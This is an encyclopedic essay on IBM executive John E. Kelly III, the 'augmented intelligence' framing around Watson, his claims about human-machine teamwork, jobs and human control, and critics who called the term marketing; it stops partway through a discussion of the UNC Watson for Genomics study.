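# John E. Kelly III on augmented intelligence, jobs and human control of AI

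## Kelly, Watson and how IBM came to speak of augmented intelligence

John E. Kelly III is an American physicist and materials engineer who spent forty years at IBM and ran its research division while the company was staking its future on artificial intelligence. He preferred "AI" to stand for *augmented intelligence*, meaning computing that extends a person's judgment and leaves the person in charge. He argued from this that work would become more interesting, people would keep making the decisions, and fear of machines as rivals was misguided. Other IBM executives also used the phrase, and their statements are often attributed only to the company, so it matters who said what and when.

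In his *Preface* to the book *Smart Machines*, Kelly credits his choice of career to childhood visits to General Electric's laboratory in Niskayuna, New York, where his father worked with vacuum tubes. He earned two degrees in physics and a doctorate in materials engineering, then joined IBM as an engineer in 1980. He led its microelectronics division and in 2007 became head of IBM Research, leading some 3,000 scientists and engineers. He retired on 31 December 2020. *John Kelly, 'Father' Of Watson Computer, Retires From IBM*, in the trade publication CRN, reports that he was running IBM's health business by then and that the company kept the option of hiring him back at $7,800 a day.

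### Watson, from quiz show to product line

The computer in that headline was first built to play one game, *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz. The clues can be on any subject, and many are built on puns. A contestant who buzzes in with a wrong answer loses money, so players have to judge how far to trust an answer as well as find one.

Kelly described how Watson played in *John Kelly III '76, physics*, an interview with Perry for the magazine of Union College, where Kelly had studied. The rules barred Watson from the internet, so every fact had to be in its own storage. For each clue, the software had to interpret the question, find possible answers, estimate the probability that the best one was right, work out a bet and press the buzzer, all in a fraction of a second. *Smart Machines* (Kelly and Hamm, 2013) puts the stored text at more than a million pages. Watson buzzed only when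 its estimated confidence was high enough.

Watson beat two past champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, in a match that IBM staged in January 2011 and that aired in February. According to MacSurfer's *IBM research stakes its future on cognitive computing*, Kelly later recalled telling the audience that day that he did not know whether Watson would win, but that it was a matter of "when not if" such a system would surpass people at the task. The best-known example offered for augmented intelligence was thus a contest in which a machine beat people. Kelly and his co-author, Hamm, addressed this difficulty directly, writing that the quiz had pitted man against machine, whereas in medicine the two would take on a challenge together.

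The nickname "father of Watson" can mislead, because Kelly was the executive who backed the project and later turned it into a business, while the computer scientist David Ferrucci led the core team of about twenty scientists. Kelly told Perry that he placed a "BIG BET" on the project in 2007. But Kelly and Hamm count more than five years of research before the broadcast, which puts the start before Kelly took over the division.

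He did so by breaking Watson up. After the show, IBM moved its abilities onto the company's cloud, where customers could build applications on them. The current version is called watsonx. In 2015 IBM announced that it had realigned its entire business strategy around cognitive computers, and it classed more than 800 of that year's 7,355 patents as cognitive. Watson Health opened in April 2015. By March 2017, according to IBM's official biography *Dr. John E. Kelly III*, he was overseeing further Watson units for education, financial services, customer engagement and the Internet of Things (everyday and industrial equipment connected to networks).

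Even then, it was hard to tell how much money this made. At the Techonomy conference in 2017, in a conversation that the magazine Worth published as *IBM's John Kelly on AI, Cognitive Computing & Security*, Kelly estimated the market for cognitive computing in business at about two trillion dollars, twice the size of the classic IT industry. When the interviewer, David Kirkpatrick, asked about revenue, Kelly answered that IBM was "infusing" Watson into all its software and services. Kirkpatrick suggested that this made the revenue hard to separate out, and Kelly agreed. By then "Watson" was a brand name, used mostly for products that had little to do with answering quiz clues.

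### The era of cognitive computing

IBM called what Watson represented "cognitive computing" before it used the term "augmented intelligence". In October 2011, eight months after the broadcast, Kelly told a company colloquium that information technology faced four grand challenges. Wladawsky-Berger (2011), who took part, lists them as nano systems, exascale machines (supercomputers capable of a billion billion calculations a second), big data and cognitive computing. Two years later, cognitive computing was being called an era and had its own book.

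*Smart Machines* is as much a company's book as Kelly's. IBM holds the copyright. Kelly explains that he had asked a handful of IBM scientists to look decades ahead, that their sketch set off debates reaching up to the top executives, and that he then asked Steve Hamm, a former technology journalist on IBM's staff, to help set out the resulting "shared belief". The opening chapter divides the history of computing into three eras:

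- **Tabulating**, from the nineteenth century into the 1940s. Mechanical machines recorded numbers and did sums, for a national census or a company's sales figures.
- **Programmable**, from the 1940s on. Electronic machines follow software in which a person has written down every step in advance, in the form "if A, then B".
- **Cognitive**, just beginning. Systems learn from data and from their dealings with people, so that programmers no longer have to anticipate every rule.

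Kelly had spent much of his career in chips, and his ideas about cognitive computing reflect that. Nearly all computers keep their memory apart from the processor, an arrangement that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, and they lose time and energy moving data between the two. Kelly and Hamm wanted machines that mix memory with processing and handle many tasks at once, somewhat as a brain does. Cognitive computing was thus the name of a research programme that ranged from the user's conversation with the machine to new materials for transistors. Watson fits this scheme a little awkwardly, because it was supposed to mark the start of the third era but ran on ordinary commercial servers of the second.

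Only a few lines of the chapter describe what people would do in the new era, but IBM's later vocabulary grew out of them. Kelly and Hamm write that the goal is "not to replicate human brains". Machines would bring analysis, memory and computing power to the partnership, and people would bring "judgment, intuition, empathy, a moral compass, and human creativity". Kelly and Hamm already use the verb "augment", though mostly to say that cognitive systems would augment our hearing, sight, taste, smell and touch.

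The promise that Watson would be a useful aid to a physician is easy to confuse with the promise that doctor and machine together would do better than either could alone. A system can fulfill the first and not the second, for instance if it helps a weak doctor but would have done better still on its own.

### An older idea

Kelly and Hamm traced the partnership between people and computers to J. C. R. Licklider, who led the US government project that grew into the internet. They quoted his 1960 forecast that brains and computing machines would soon be "coupled together very tightly". *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) had proposed a division of labour close to theirs, in which people would set the goals and formulate the hypotheses, and computers would do the routine work that prepares the way for insight and decision.

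Two further points in the paper are awkward for anyone who wants to make partnership a permanent principle. First, Licklider distinguished true symbiosis from "semi-automatic" systems, whose designers had tried to automate everything and fallen short. The people who remained in them were "there more to help than to be helped", though from outside such a system can look just like a partnership. Second, he expected symbiosis to end. He wrote that it was "probably not the ultimate paradigm", because machines might in time outdo the brain at most of the work then reserved for it. He thought the period before that could last ten years or five hundred, and would be the most creative in human history. The opening chapter of *Smart Machines* includes his forecast of tight coupling between people and computers but omits his expectation that it would be temporary.

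The word "augment" has a different origin, in Douglas Engelbart's 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*. Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute who later invented the computer mouse, meant raising a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find a solution. He treated tools, language, working methods and training as one system, and thought that improving only the computer would waste most of the gain.

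### The white paper of 2015

Kelly brought the two vocabularies together in October 2015, in a white paper for IBM. The Computing Research Association (CRA), a North American body of university departments and industrial laboratories, published an abridgement under his name, titled *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing*. He begins by complaining that Hollywood and the media had turned artificial intelligence into "everything from savior to scourge of humanity". He writes that the technology's future will be "cognitive, not 'artificial'".

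Kelly defines cognitive systems as ones that "learn at scale, reason with purpose, and naturally interact with humans". He contrasts them with earlier systems, which were deterministic, meaning that they followed written rules and always gave the same output for the same input. Cognitive systems are probabilistic. They produce hypotheses and recommendations, as Watson did when it attached a confidence to each candidate answer, and they can work on the 80 percent of the world's data that is "unstructured" (documents, images and speech rather than tables). Kelly keeps the three eras from the book and treats the *Jeopardy!* win as the start of the third.

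Kelly then writes, "None of this involves either sentience or autonomy on the part of machines." Much of his later argument rests on this claim. He says the technology augments the human ability to understand complex systems and act on them, and he calls the result "augmented intelligence".

Sentience, the capacity to feel or experience anything, is easy enough to set aside for a system like Watson. Autonomy is harder, because it can mean choosing how to meet a goal or choosing the goal itself. Kelly and Hamm had written that people would set objectives for learning machines and that the machines would "work out the details of how to meet those goals", which is autonomy in the first sense. The white paper's list of "uniquely human qualities" includes "self-directed goals", along with common sense and ethical values, which suggests that Kelly had the second sense in mind. On this reading,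 a machine lacks autonomy as long as a person sets its purposes, however many steps it takes unsupervised.

Kelly also proposed judging the technology by return on investment, new markets, cured diseases and lives saved. He did not include the Turing test, which assesses whether a machine's conversation can pass for a person's.

### "Augmented" becomes company policy

In June 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public how government should prepare for artificial intelligence. IBM's response gave the new phrase more prominence than before. Niepelt's *Cognitive Computing* reproduces a passage in which the company says it is "guided by the term 'augmented intelligence' rather than 'artificial intelligence'". IBM distinguishes systems that "enhance and scale human expertise" from systems that try to replicate all of human intelligence. It then describes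 cognitive computing as its approach to augmented intelligence and Watson as the form in which it sells that approach.

Even there, "augmented intelligence" did not replace "artificial intelligence". Banavar (2016) announced the reply on IBM's blog, in *Charting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, and wrote of "AI, or 'cognitive,' systems". The closing remarks, which WRAL TechWire printed, recommend artificial intelligence for the sake of "Intelligence Augmentation" and predict a gradual progression "from cognitive tool to assistant to collaborator to coach to mediator". That progression is hard to square with the contrast between helping people and replacing them, since a coach tells people what to do.

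Others shared IBM's view. In replies that OSTP published, Microsoft looked forward to machines that "augment and extend human abilities", and Susan Epstein, a computer scientist at Hunter College, called much the same idea "collaborative intelligence". But the choice between augmenting and replacing workers was disputed in 2016. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to federal robotics research that funded only machines working alongside people, arguing that machines which replace workers had historically brought larger economic benefits.

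Most of the quotable lines from the following months came from others at IBM, not Kelly. The blogger Hobson (2017), in *How to put AI into cognitive perspective*, remembered first hearing "augmented intelligence" in the summer of 2016 from Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2017, Rometty said she disliked the term "artificial intelligence" because it "carries some baggage with it". She preferred "cognitive", according to Zillman (2017) in *At Davos, IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Downplays Fears of a Robot Takeover*. The phrase "augmented—not artificial—intelligence" comes from sponsored text that IBM (2017) placed on a defence news site that same month. Rob High, chief technology officer of the Watson business, and David Kenny, who ran it, also spoke of augmented intelligence.

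Kelly was more relaxed about the term "artificial intelligence", though he cared what people took it to mean. In the Techonomy conversation later in 2017 he used it and "AI" throughout, listed "artificial intelligence and cognitive" among IBM's imperatives, and once combined the two as "cognitive AI". He still spoke of augmentation, telling Worth's interviewer that he could not think of an industry or a decision "that can't be augmented by a machine".

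Both IBM and Kelly kept the language after he left the company. IBM's *Augmenting Human Intelligence* (2023) commits the company to AI that supports people rather than operating as "completely separate, autonomous entities". In the September 2024 Union College interview, Kelly told Perry that he likes to think of AI "more as 'augmented intelligence'", and that it is "roughly like calculators augmenting our ability to do math quicker".

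The comparison with a calculator shows that the same device can automate a task and augment its user. A calculator automates long division, meaning that it does a task a person did before. It also augments the person, who still chooses which sum to do and what to make of the result. Unlike a calculator, Kelly said, the machine learns, and with generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other new material) "it can construct its own interpretation of data".

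## Kelly's case that AI helps people and leaves them in charge

The systems Kelly sold gave advice, on cancer treatment among other things, so he had to explain what role people would still have. In talks and writings over about a decade, he made four claims: a person working with a machine does better than either does alone; the person makes the decisions; work changes, mostly for the better, but does not disappear; and machines of this kind will not become our rivals.

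Kelly's case depends mostly on the claim that a person and a machine working together outperform the machine alone. If they do, an employer has a commercial reason to keep the person, and nobody has to trust IBM's good intentions. If the machine does just as well alone, people would need another reason to stay in charge, such as law or ethics.

### Teamwork

Kelly became more certain of this claim over the years. In 2013, in Scientific American's *Will IBM's Watson Usher in a New Era of Cognitive Computing?*, he said only that "we're starting to see" people and machines together become better than the sum of the parts. In an October 2015 keynote at an IBM colloquium in San Francisco, he said "all the studies" showed it, according to the notes in IBM's *Live Blogging from the Cognitive Colloquium*. At the 2017 Techonomy conference, he said that "man and machine always beats a man or a machine"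 in every study he had seen, according to the transcript Worth published. He named no study in either talk, but elsewhere he cited as proof freestyle chess, in which people and programs play as a team.

Kelly made the strong claim that a person and an AI together always outperform either one alone, which is called human–AI synergy. Human augmentation, where a person does better with AI than without it, would be enough to sell a product.

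Kelly did explain why it should be true. At Techonomy, he said that people train Watson until it gets stuck, then give it more input or another perspective, and it starts learning again. Meanwhile, he said, the doctor, lawyer, tax accountant or call-centre operator working with it gets smarter too. One of his examples came from the Cleveland Clinic's medical school, where students explored complicated cases with Watson. He told Scientific American that when Watson got stuck, a student could often help it continue by teaching it the meaning of a word.

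For that to work, Kelly said, the person and the machine need an "impedance match". The term comes from electrical engineering, where part of a signal passing between two circuits bounces back unless their impedances (roughly, their opposition to alternating current) match. Kelly meant that the machine has to detect whether the person understands what it is doing, and explain it another way if not, while the person has to understand the machine well enough to improve it. He added that the system would achieve little unless it was part of a professional's ordinary workflow. These conditions are sensible, but they make "always" hard to refute, because if a pair does worse than the machine alone, a defender of the claim can say that the two were badly matched.

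At Techonomy, Kelly said that roughly a third of the decisions people make are good, a third are "sort of okay" and a third are bad. He said AI would raise the middle third to the standard of the best and prevent most of the bad ones, "if the human-machine interface is correct". He said he had seen this pattern in every industry, from top physicians to call centres, but he gave no data for these proportions. Kirkpatrick, the interviewer, called it "a philosophical point".

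A few minutes later, Kelly was using the thirds to describe people rather than decisions. He said doctors who complained that Watson told them nothing new belonged to the "one-third that always gets it right", and that some of the "trailing third" might find it threatening. If everyone makes some bad decisions, a second opinion helps everyone, and a person and the machine together may well do better than the machine alone. But if some people make most of the bad decisions, the advice helps most where the person adds least to it, and a hospital might wonder why it needs the weaker doctor to pass it on.

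Kelly's best reply was that specialists are scarce. He said the head of Manipal Hospital in India had told him that the country had only 750 oncologists for the 300 million people who could afford to see one, or one for every 400,000. Where there is no specialist to replace, a general doctor with good specialist advice is plainly better than one without it. This is an argument for augmentation, but it would hold just as well if the machine did better alone.

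### Decisions

Kelly described a cognitive system as one that offers ranked hypotheses, with a confidence level for each, and leaves the choice to a person. His full white paper illustrates this with Watson's most famous mistake. In the final round of the first *Jeopardy!* game, the clue in the category U.S. cities asked for a city whose largest airport is named for a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named for a battle. The answer was Chicago, but Watson wrote "Toronto", followed by five question marks.

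Kelly points out that Watson was only 14 percent confident in Toronto. In an ordinary round, that would have kept it from buzzing, but every contestant must answer in the final round. Watson gave a wrong answer, but it had fairly estimated that the answer was likely to be wrong. CBS News' *Artificial intelligence positioned to be a game-changer* also shows Watson getting another clue with a wager right, when it guessed Baghdad with 32 percent confidence.

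Neither result proves much by itself. A confidence level is a probability, so about one in seven of the answers Watson gave at 14 percent confidence should be right, and about a third of those at 32 percent. If the levels match how often Watson is right over many cases, a user can act on them, for example by ordering another test when confidence is low. Inaccurate levels are worse than none, because they seem to give the user a reason to trust or distrust the answer.

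In the quiz, however, the software buzzed automatically, based on its confidence and a rule that programmers had set beforehand. In a hospital, a doctor would make the decision. Kelly told the Techonomy audience that Watson would go through thousands of pages of a patient's records, the medical literature and what it had learned at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. It would then recommend a treatment and give its reasons, along with the supporting articles and earlier patients for comparison. The doctor could challenge the recommendation, and Kelly imagined one saying, "Maybe we should get a new MRI before we make that recommendation."

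Kelly promised that customers would keep their data and any insights drawn from it. He also promised that IBM would tell them when it was using AI, how and where it had trained the system, and how Watson had reached a decision. Kirkpatrick asked whether such openness would be standard in IBM's cognitive products, and Kelly answered, "Across the board." He said Watson was "not a black box", since any physician could click through its "entire decision tree". In 2013 he had explained why this mattered, saying that a recommendation may surprise people and that they want to know where it came from before they act on it.

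The promise to explain each decision was the hardest to keep, and speakers at IBM's own colloquium had already described the difficulty in 2015. John Smith of IBM Research said of deep learning's layered neural networks, then spreading through the field, that "it's difficult for humans to understand how they're reasoning", according to IBM's notes. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thought the reasons behind an answer could never be fully clear, whether it came from a person or a machine. A list of supporting articles helps an oncologist but doesn't show why the software ranked one treatment above another. When Jane Long, a member of the Techonomy audience, asked Kelly what transparency meant to him, he talked mostly about references, evidence and the handling of clients' data, and offered to explain the machine learning to anyone who wanted it.

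Kelly himself warned that slight changes to the training data could cause a system to do things "orthogonal to what you think". A doctor might not notice this even after reading every cited article.

The growth of data, Kelly's reason for wanting AI, makes the doctor's job even harder. He said the world's data was doubling every 12 to 18 months, and that with AI's help human decision making could "go up that exponential curve with it". But people read no faster than before, so the person in charge can check a smaller and smaller share of the data behind each recommendation.

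### Jobs

Kelly discusses jobs in two short paragraphs of the abridgement that CRA published. He grants that cognitive computing will do some things better than people, which he says machines have done "since the dawn of civilization". "What has always happened", he writes, "is that higher value is found in new skills". He argues that people and their institutions adapt, and he sees "no reason to believe it will be different this time". With so much new knowledge and opportunity, he expects work to become "ever-more interesting, challenging, and valuable".

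Kelly returned to the subject in an essay for Time in March 2016, after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at the board game Go. He congratulated both sides and wrote that whenever AI takes on the best people in a field, the only real winner is "humanity itself". He also wrote that cognitive computing "promises to be an engine for high-value job creation". He names jobs for "skilled data workers" and developers, who would supply the systems with data and build on them. He does not estimate how many jobs there would be or discuss people whose work the systems might take over.

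The argument from history needs several premises that Kelly does not defend. The past has to be a fair guide to the future, and there must continue to be valuable work that people do better than machines. People who lose one kind of work have to be able to learn the next kind before machines can do it. There also has to be enough demand for the new work to employ them, at wages that make retraining worthwhile.

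That last premise is a particular problem for Kelly, because he says the cognitive era differs in kind from the two before it. The more seriously we take that claim, the less we can infer about Watson's effect on office work from the mainframe's.

The difficulty surfaced in his San Francisco keynote, where he quoted Thomas Watson Jr., who ran IBM in the 1950s and 1960s, as saying that computers free people from "menial or repetitive forms of thinking" and leave more room for creativity. On that view, machines do the dull work. Kelly, however, said cognitive computing had moved from replacing menial tasks to augmenting people on problems that nobody could solve before. If machines share the interesting work too, that raises the question of what remains for people alone. Kelly's answer was compassion, intuition and value judgements, which he did not see machines having. He offered this as an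 observation, and the talk gives no other limit on the work machines might take on.

### Superintelligence

In the white paper, Kelly calls man versus machine a "misguided fiction" and writes that neither science nor economics supports the fear of superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking. He gives very little argument for this. He treats the controversy as part of an old debate between people who believe in progress and people who fear it. He writes that "the verdict is in" among scientists: the research is worth pursuing, and researchers should act responsibly. A scientist could agree with both points and still worry about superintelligence.

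Kelly makes the economic half of the case in his essay in Time. He writes that the goal is "neither self-awareness nor autonomy", because "there is little value in trying to re-create human capability". On his argument, businesses want help with decisions, so that is what companies will build. This may well have been true of IBM's customers in 2016, but it is a weak reason to think that nobody would build a more general machine, because other people were openly trying. CBS News reported that IBM's philosophy was to "keep the machine dependent on man" while others wanted something closer to human intelligence. At the San Francisco colloquium, a few hours after Kelly's keynote, John Laird of the University of Michigan told a panel, "My goal is general intelligence." He was working on a robot that would learn new tasks by asking people for help until it no longer had to ask.

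Rometty, Kelly's chief executive, made a more definite argument in a 2016 interview with Gerard Baker of *The Wall Street Journal*. Outlook Business' *IBM's Big Bet on Cognitive Intelligence* prints edited excerpts. Rometty said most of the worry about superintelligent machines comes from talk of unsupervised learning, "which has not yet been solved", whereas Watson "is supervised learning".

In supervised learning, people give the system examples labelled with the right answers, such as cancer cases whose outcomes doctors already know. In unsupervised learning, the system looks for patterns in unlabelled data. "Supervised" therefore describes the examples, though a listener could easily think it means that a person watches what the system does afterwards. Researchers were also working to remove the limit. At the colloquium a year earlier, Bengio had named large-scale unsupervised learning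 as a main challenge for the field. Jerome Pesenti, who ran Watson's core technology, said he would like to build a system that learned with very weak supervision, as young children do. Today's language models learn mostly from unlabelled text.

Kelly came closest to making an argument of his own in a 2020 speech in Rome, reported by the Catholic news site Crux. He said AI machines "don't have a consciousness" and are "simply a reflection of us as humans". A newly built one is "dumb", he said, and learns only "by what we teach it". He meant this partly as a warning, since a machine that reflects people will absorb their biases. It is less convincing as reassurance, because a program can beat a Go champion without being conscious. AlphaGo reached that level partly by playing against itself, which took it beyond what its makers could have taught it.

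### The "AI versus AI war"

Kelly himself described some of the hardest cases for his position. At Techonomy, Kirkpatrick asked whether defenders of computer networks could stay ahead of attackers. Kelly thought so, but he expected a new kind of threat from malicious software that would enter a network, learn what was attacking it and change itself on the fly. He predicted that cybersecurity would become "an AI versus AI war", in which the only defence would be smarter AI agents that could "find, trap, destroy, and divert" the intruders.

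It is hard to see how a person who weighs ranked hypotheses and picks one would fit into that war. The problem also extends beyond cybersecurity. Kelly notes in the Time essay that real-world decisions often have to come "in seconds, if not milliseconds", and he said in San Francisco that self-driving vehicles would have to make instant decisions.

The white paper's denial of autonomy is consistent with this if it means only that machines do not choose their own purposes, since the bank still decides that it wants its network defended. But then the claim that people make the decisions means only that they set the goals and rules in advance. The claim about teamwork is also weaker, because a defender who waits for a person's approval may lose to an attacker who does not. Kelly concluded that the United States "had better lead in AI", which is a reason to build more capable agents quickly.

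His remarks on *60 Minutes*, the CBS news programme, suggest the same thing. Five years after the *Jeopardy!* match, he told Charlie Rose that IBM had "let go" of Watson. He often felt as though he had been "putting my child on a school bus" and "would no longer have control over it". The remark can be read mildly, since the quiz's rules forbade any interference, the worst outcome was a lost game, and Kelly's team had chosen the task and the training. Still, people control most software this way, by doing what they can before it runs.

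The comparison to a child fits poorly with Kelly's 2024 comparison to a calculator. Parents accept the school bus because they want the child to become independent eventually. When Rose suggested that Watson had been born and was now in adolescence, Kelly called it "a great analogy".

### Safeguards and the Rome Call

Kelly wrote in a statement for the Rome Call website that AI could make the world healthier and more prosperous, provided its makers develop it "according to human values and interests from the beginning". That way, people would not have to impose their priorities on a finished system.

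The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that advises the pope, drew up the Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020. Kelly signed the charter for IBM on 28 February that year, alongside Microsoft, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. It calls for education and regulation and sets out six principles. Under five of them, AI systems should be understandable, unbiased and reliable, be able to benefit everyone, and keep people's private data secure. The remaining principle, on accountability, is that "there must always be someone who takes responsibility for what a machine does" (Rome Call, *The Call*).

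CommBox's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* also reproduces a passage on jobs from the charter, in which the signatories commit to seeking AI whose "sole goal" is not greater profit or "the gradual replacement of people in the workplace". Because of the word "sole", a company could replace its staff and still comply, provided it had some other aim as well.

Kelly told *The Wall Street Journal* that the document was the first he knew of in which the Vatican had set guidelines for a technology, and the first that it had invited a big technology company to sign, according to McCormick's *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* (2020). In a *Boston Globe* essay that spring, *A call for ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2020), Kelly urged the leaders of all the great religions to join, along with "right-minded companies" and governments. He also said that Pope Francis wanted to know whether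 AI would reach everyone or "further bifurcate the haves and the have-not's", according to RAND's *Catholic Church and Tech Companies Join to Call for Transparency in AI* (2020). Kelly's argument about jobs had left out this question, but in his speech in Rome he answered that richer countries had to share the technology with developing ones.

How much the principles require depends on who interprets them. Stuart Madnick, a professor of information technology at MIT, told McCormick that perhaps nobody would reject the basic idea of transparency, but two people could mean different things by it. A page of references for the doctor would satisfy some people, but others would want to know how the software had weighed the references.

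The accountability principle is weaker than Kelly's older claim that people make the decisions. A company can take responsibility for what its AI security agents did in a few milliseconds even if no person approved it. The Rome Call is therefore easier to reconcile with an AI versus AI war than the white paper is, but it loses the idea of a person who considers the machine's advice and then chooses.

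By 2024 Kelly no longer thought principles would be enough. In the interview with Perry, he said that using AI constructively requires honouring the Rome Call "in conjunction with targeted government regulations". He did not say which uses the regulations should target.

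## The case that the term was marketing

Critics who call "augmented intelligence" marketing can mean that IBM chose the term to calm its customers, that IBM used it to keep governments from interfering, or that Watson could not do what the advertisements promised. Each accusation needs its own evidence, and the third is the only one on which a critic confronted Kelly in person.

### A word for nervous buyers

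Carole Irgang, an executive at IBM iX, IBM's consulting and design unit, told an advertisers' conference in 2019, "I'd like to rebrand 'artificial intelligence' as 'augmented intelligence.'" According to WARC, a marketing publication, she wanted people to see that "humans are not going away" and that robots are "not taking over."

Irgang's remark is candid, but it is weak evidence of why IBM adopted the term, because Kelly had used it in print four years earlier and she was describing a change she still hoped to see. Rometty's complaint in 2017 that "artificial intelligence" carried baggage is better evidence, because she was running the company at the time. A columnist also recalls in KMWorld's *AI The issue is execution* that when IBM set up its Watson business in 2014, it spoke of "cognitive computing" because AI seemed too strong a term. Kelly's white paper opens with a complaint about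 public fears, so he too wanted to reassure people, but he based his case for the term on what the machines could and couldn't do.

IBM also put the label on products that had little to do with the idea. Its Bluewolf unit offered telecoms companies an "augmented intelligence" service that combined Watson with Einstein, Salesforce's AI. Michel Morvan objected in BetaNews that this only added one AI to another, in a piece titled *AI + AI does not augmented intelligence make*. He thought the term should mean people and machines together reaching insights neither could reach alone, which is close to Kelly's own claim about teamwork. Morvan runs a company that sells decision software, so he had a commercial interest in the distinction.

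Licklider and Engelbart had the idea decades before IBM's campaign, which is the usual reply to the charge, but an old idea can still make a good slogan. A stronger reply is that the American Medical Association (AMA), which was not selling Watson, also took up the term. In June 2018 the AMA adopted its first policy on AI under the title "Augmented Intelligence in Health Care". A board report the month before had argued that "in healthcare a more appropriate term is 'augmented intelligence'", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy*. The AMA kept the abbreviation, and its *AMA passes first policy recommendations on augmented intelligence* refers to "augmented intelligence (AI)".

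The AMA acted almost three years after Kelly's white paper, so it may have borrowed the term. An association of doctors also has its own reasons to like a term that keeps a role for doctors. But the AMA attached requirements that a product can fail to meet. A tool was supposed to support a clinician's judgement and not override it, and its makers were to test it under realistic conditions, be open about it and look for bias. IBM, by contrast, wrote in 2023 that all its AI systems "are designed to augment, not replace, human intelligence". If everything a company sells is augmented intelligence, a buyer learns nothing about any particular product from the name.

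### A word for Congress

The second charge concerns David Kenny, who ran the Watson business, more than Kelly. On 27 June 2017 Kenny wrote an open letter to Congress. The next day IBM hosted a briefing for the new congressional AI caucus, as the Office of Congressman John Delaney's *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress* had announced. Kenny rejected "dystopian views" of mass unemployment or an AI "overlord". He argued that AI was meant to augment people's decisions, not to replace workers, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM Watson SVP to Congress*.

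The letter also had a policy agenda. Kenny told Congress to drop any idea of taxing automation, and he said a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would not solve the problem of automated work. The real disaster, he wrote, would be "abandoning or inhibiting cognitive technology".

Gizmodo's *IBM Is Clueless About AI Risks*, published that week, was hostile but included serious replies. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said IBM had staked the company on AI and therefore feared taxes and restrictions. He objected to how Kenny dismissed "fearful prophets". These included the Nobel laureates Robert Shiller, Michael Spence and Paul Krugman on jobs, and Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky on machines that outgrow human control.

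Kenny had written that the fears fall away "when you actually do the science of machine intelligence", but Turing and Minsky had done a good deal of that science and still worried. That doesn't show the worry is justified, but it is evidence against Kenny's claim. Russell added that a nuclear engineer who studies meltdowns helps the industry. In his view, the Chernobyl disaster had ruined nuclear power's reputation, not talk of risk.

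Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, said the letter read "more like a corporate press release". Kenny had written that critical decisions require human judgement, morals and intuition, and that AI does not change this. Tallinn replied that this would be true "if things go well", since increasingly autonomous systems will stop and hand back control at the critical moment only if engineers work out how to make them do it. His point applies equally to Kelly's white paper, which treats cognitive systems' lack of autonomy as a given, while on Tallinn's view somebody has to build it in and maintain it.

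Francesca Rossi defended the letter, telling Gizmodo that some people were "needlessly raising fears that are unfounded". She worried that such fears would lead to rules that stifled responsible innovation. Gizmodo introduced her only as a professor at the University of Padova, but she was on leave and working as a research scientist at IBM, according to Worth's biography *Francesca Rossi*. Readers would have taken the letter's only defender in the article for an outsider, though her job doesn't make her wrong.

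Kenny accepted one obligation, writing that people have a right to ask how a system reached its suggestion and that the industry has a responsibility to answer. IBM was already advertising this kind of openness as an advantage over its rivals, so this was a small concession. Kelly had called man versus machine a "misguided fiction", but in 2020 he signed a charter that called for regulation, so the charge that the term was marketing fits Kenny's letter better than it fits Kelly.

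### Claims without papers

In November 2015, a month after Kelly's white paper, the AI researcher Roger Schank attacked IBM's other label, "cognitive computing", and called Watson "a fraud". Schank had founded a company called Cognitive Systems in 1981, and he thought IBM liked his words but had not read his work. His example in *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI* (2015) is an advertisement in which Watson identifies the themes of Bob Dylan's songs as "time passes" and "love fades". Schank writes that anyone who remembered the 1960s would call Dylan a protest singer, but "The Times They Are a-Changin'" never mentions Vietnam or civil rights, so a program that counts words would miss the point. He argues that reasoning requires goals, plans and knowledge of the world.

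Schank was criticizing IBM and Ann Rubin, an IBM advertising executive who had told the trade magazine Adweek that cognitive computing could help people "outthink cancer". He underrated what a machine can get from words. Today's language models learn from patterns in text and can explain the politics of a Dylan song. His criticism was better founded for the Watson of 2015, but it is much weaker against the term "augmented", which implies less about the machine's abilities than "cognitive" does. Schank had also wanted computers that would be "more useful to people".

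Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected to IBM's claims rather than the label. In Xconomy's *Etzioni on A.I. Hype, Reality, Lifesaving Potential, and More* (2017), he called AI a "marketing bandwagon" and IBM Watson the worst offender, and said Watson's healthcare claims "just are not backed up by data". Like Kelly, he thought fears of a machine takeover were unrealistic, though he took worries about jobs seriously.

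At Techonomy that autumn, Kelly faced the same objection. Asked about trouble with a cancer project in Texas, he said, "I don't think we've had real problems", and complained that the press would find "some doctor in Timbuktu" who had learned nothing from Watson. Then the cardiologist Eric Topol spoke from the audience. According to the transcript in Worth, he said he had high regard for IBM's work, but that its full-page advertisements had no peer-reviewed papers to back them up. He mentioned the claim on *60 Minutes* that Watson had affected 30 percent of patients at the University of North Carolina (UNC), and asked Kelly to be more transparent.

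Kelly replied that the UNC paper would appear within 30 to 60 days and that another 37 papers were in peer review. He called the results "incredibly impressive" and expected publication to make some of the critics "just go away".

### What the North Carolina study measured

The paper came out online on 20 November 2017, so Kelly kept that promise. In *Enhancing Next-Generation Sequencing-Guided Cancer Care Through Cognitive Computing*, Patel, Michelini and colleagues tested Watson for Genomics, software that takes a list of the mutations in a tumour and looks for drugs or clinical trials that target them. A panel of doctors and scientists at UNC, the molecular tumor board, already did this. In November 2015, the researchers ran the cases of 1,018 patients through Watson, at under three minutes a case. UNC had analysed these patients' tumours between 2011 and 2015.

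The television figures came from Ned Sharpless, who ran the UNC cancer centre. He told CBS News that Watson matched the board's findings in 99 percent of cases and found something new in 30 percent. The published numbers are slightly better. Watson flagged every mutation the board considered "actionable", meaning it might guide treatment, and found additional actionable mutations in 323 patients, or 32 percent.

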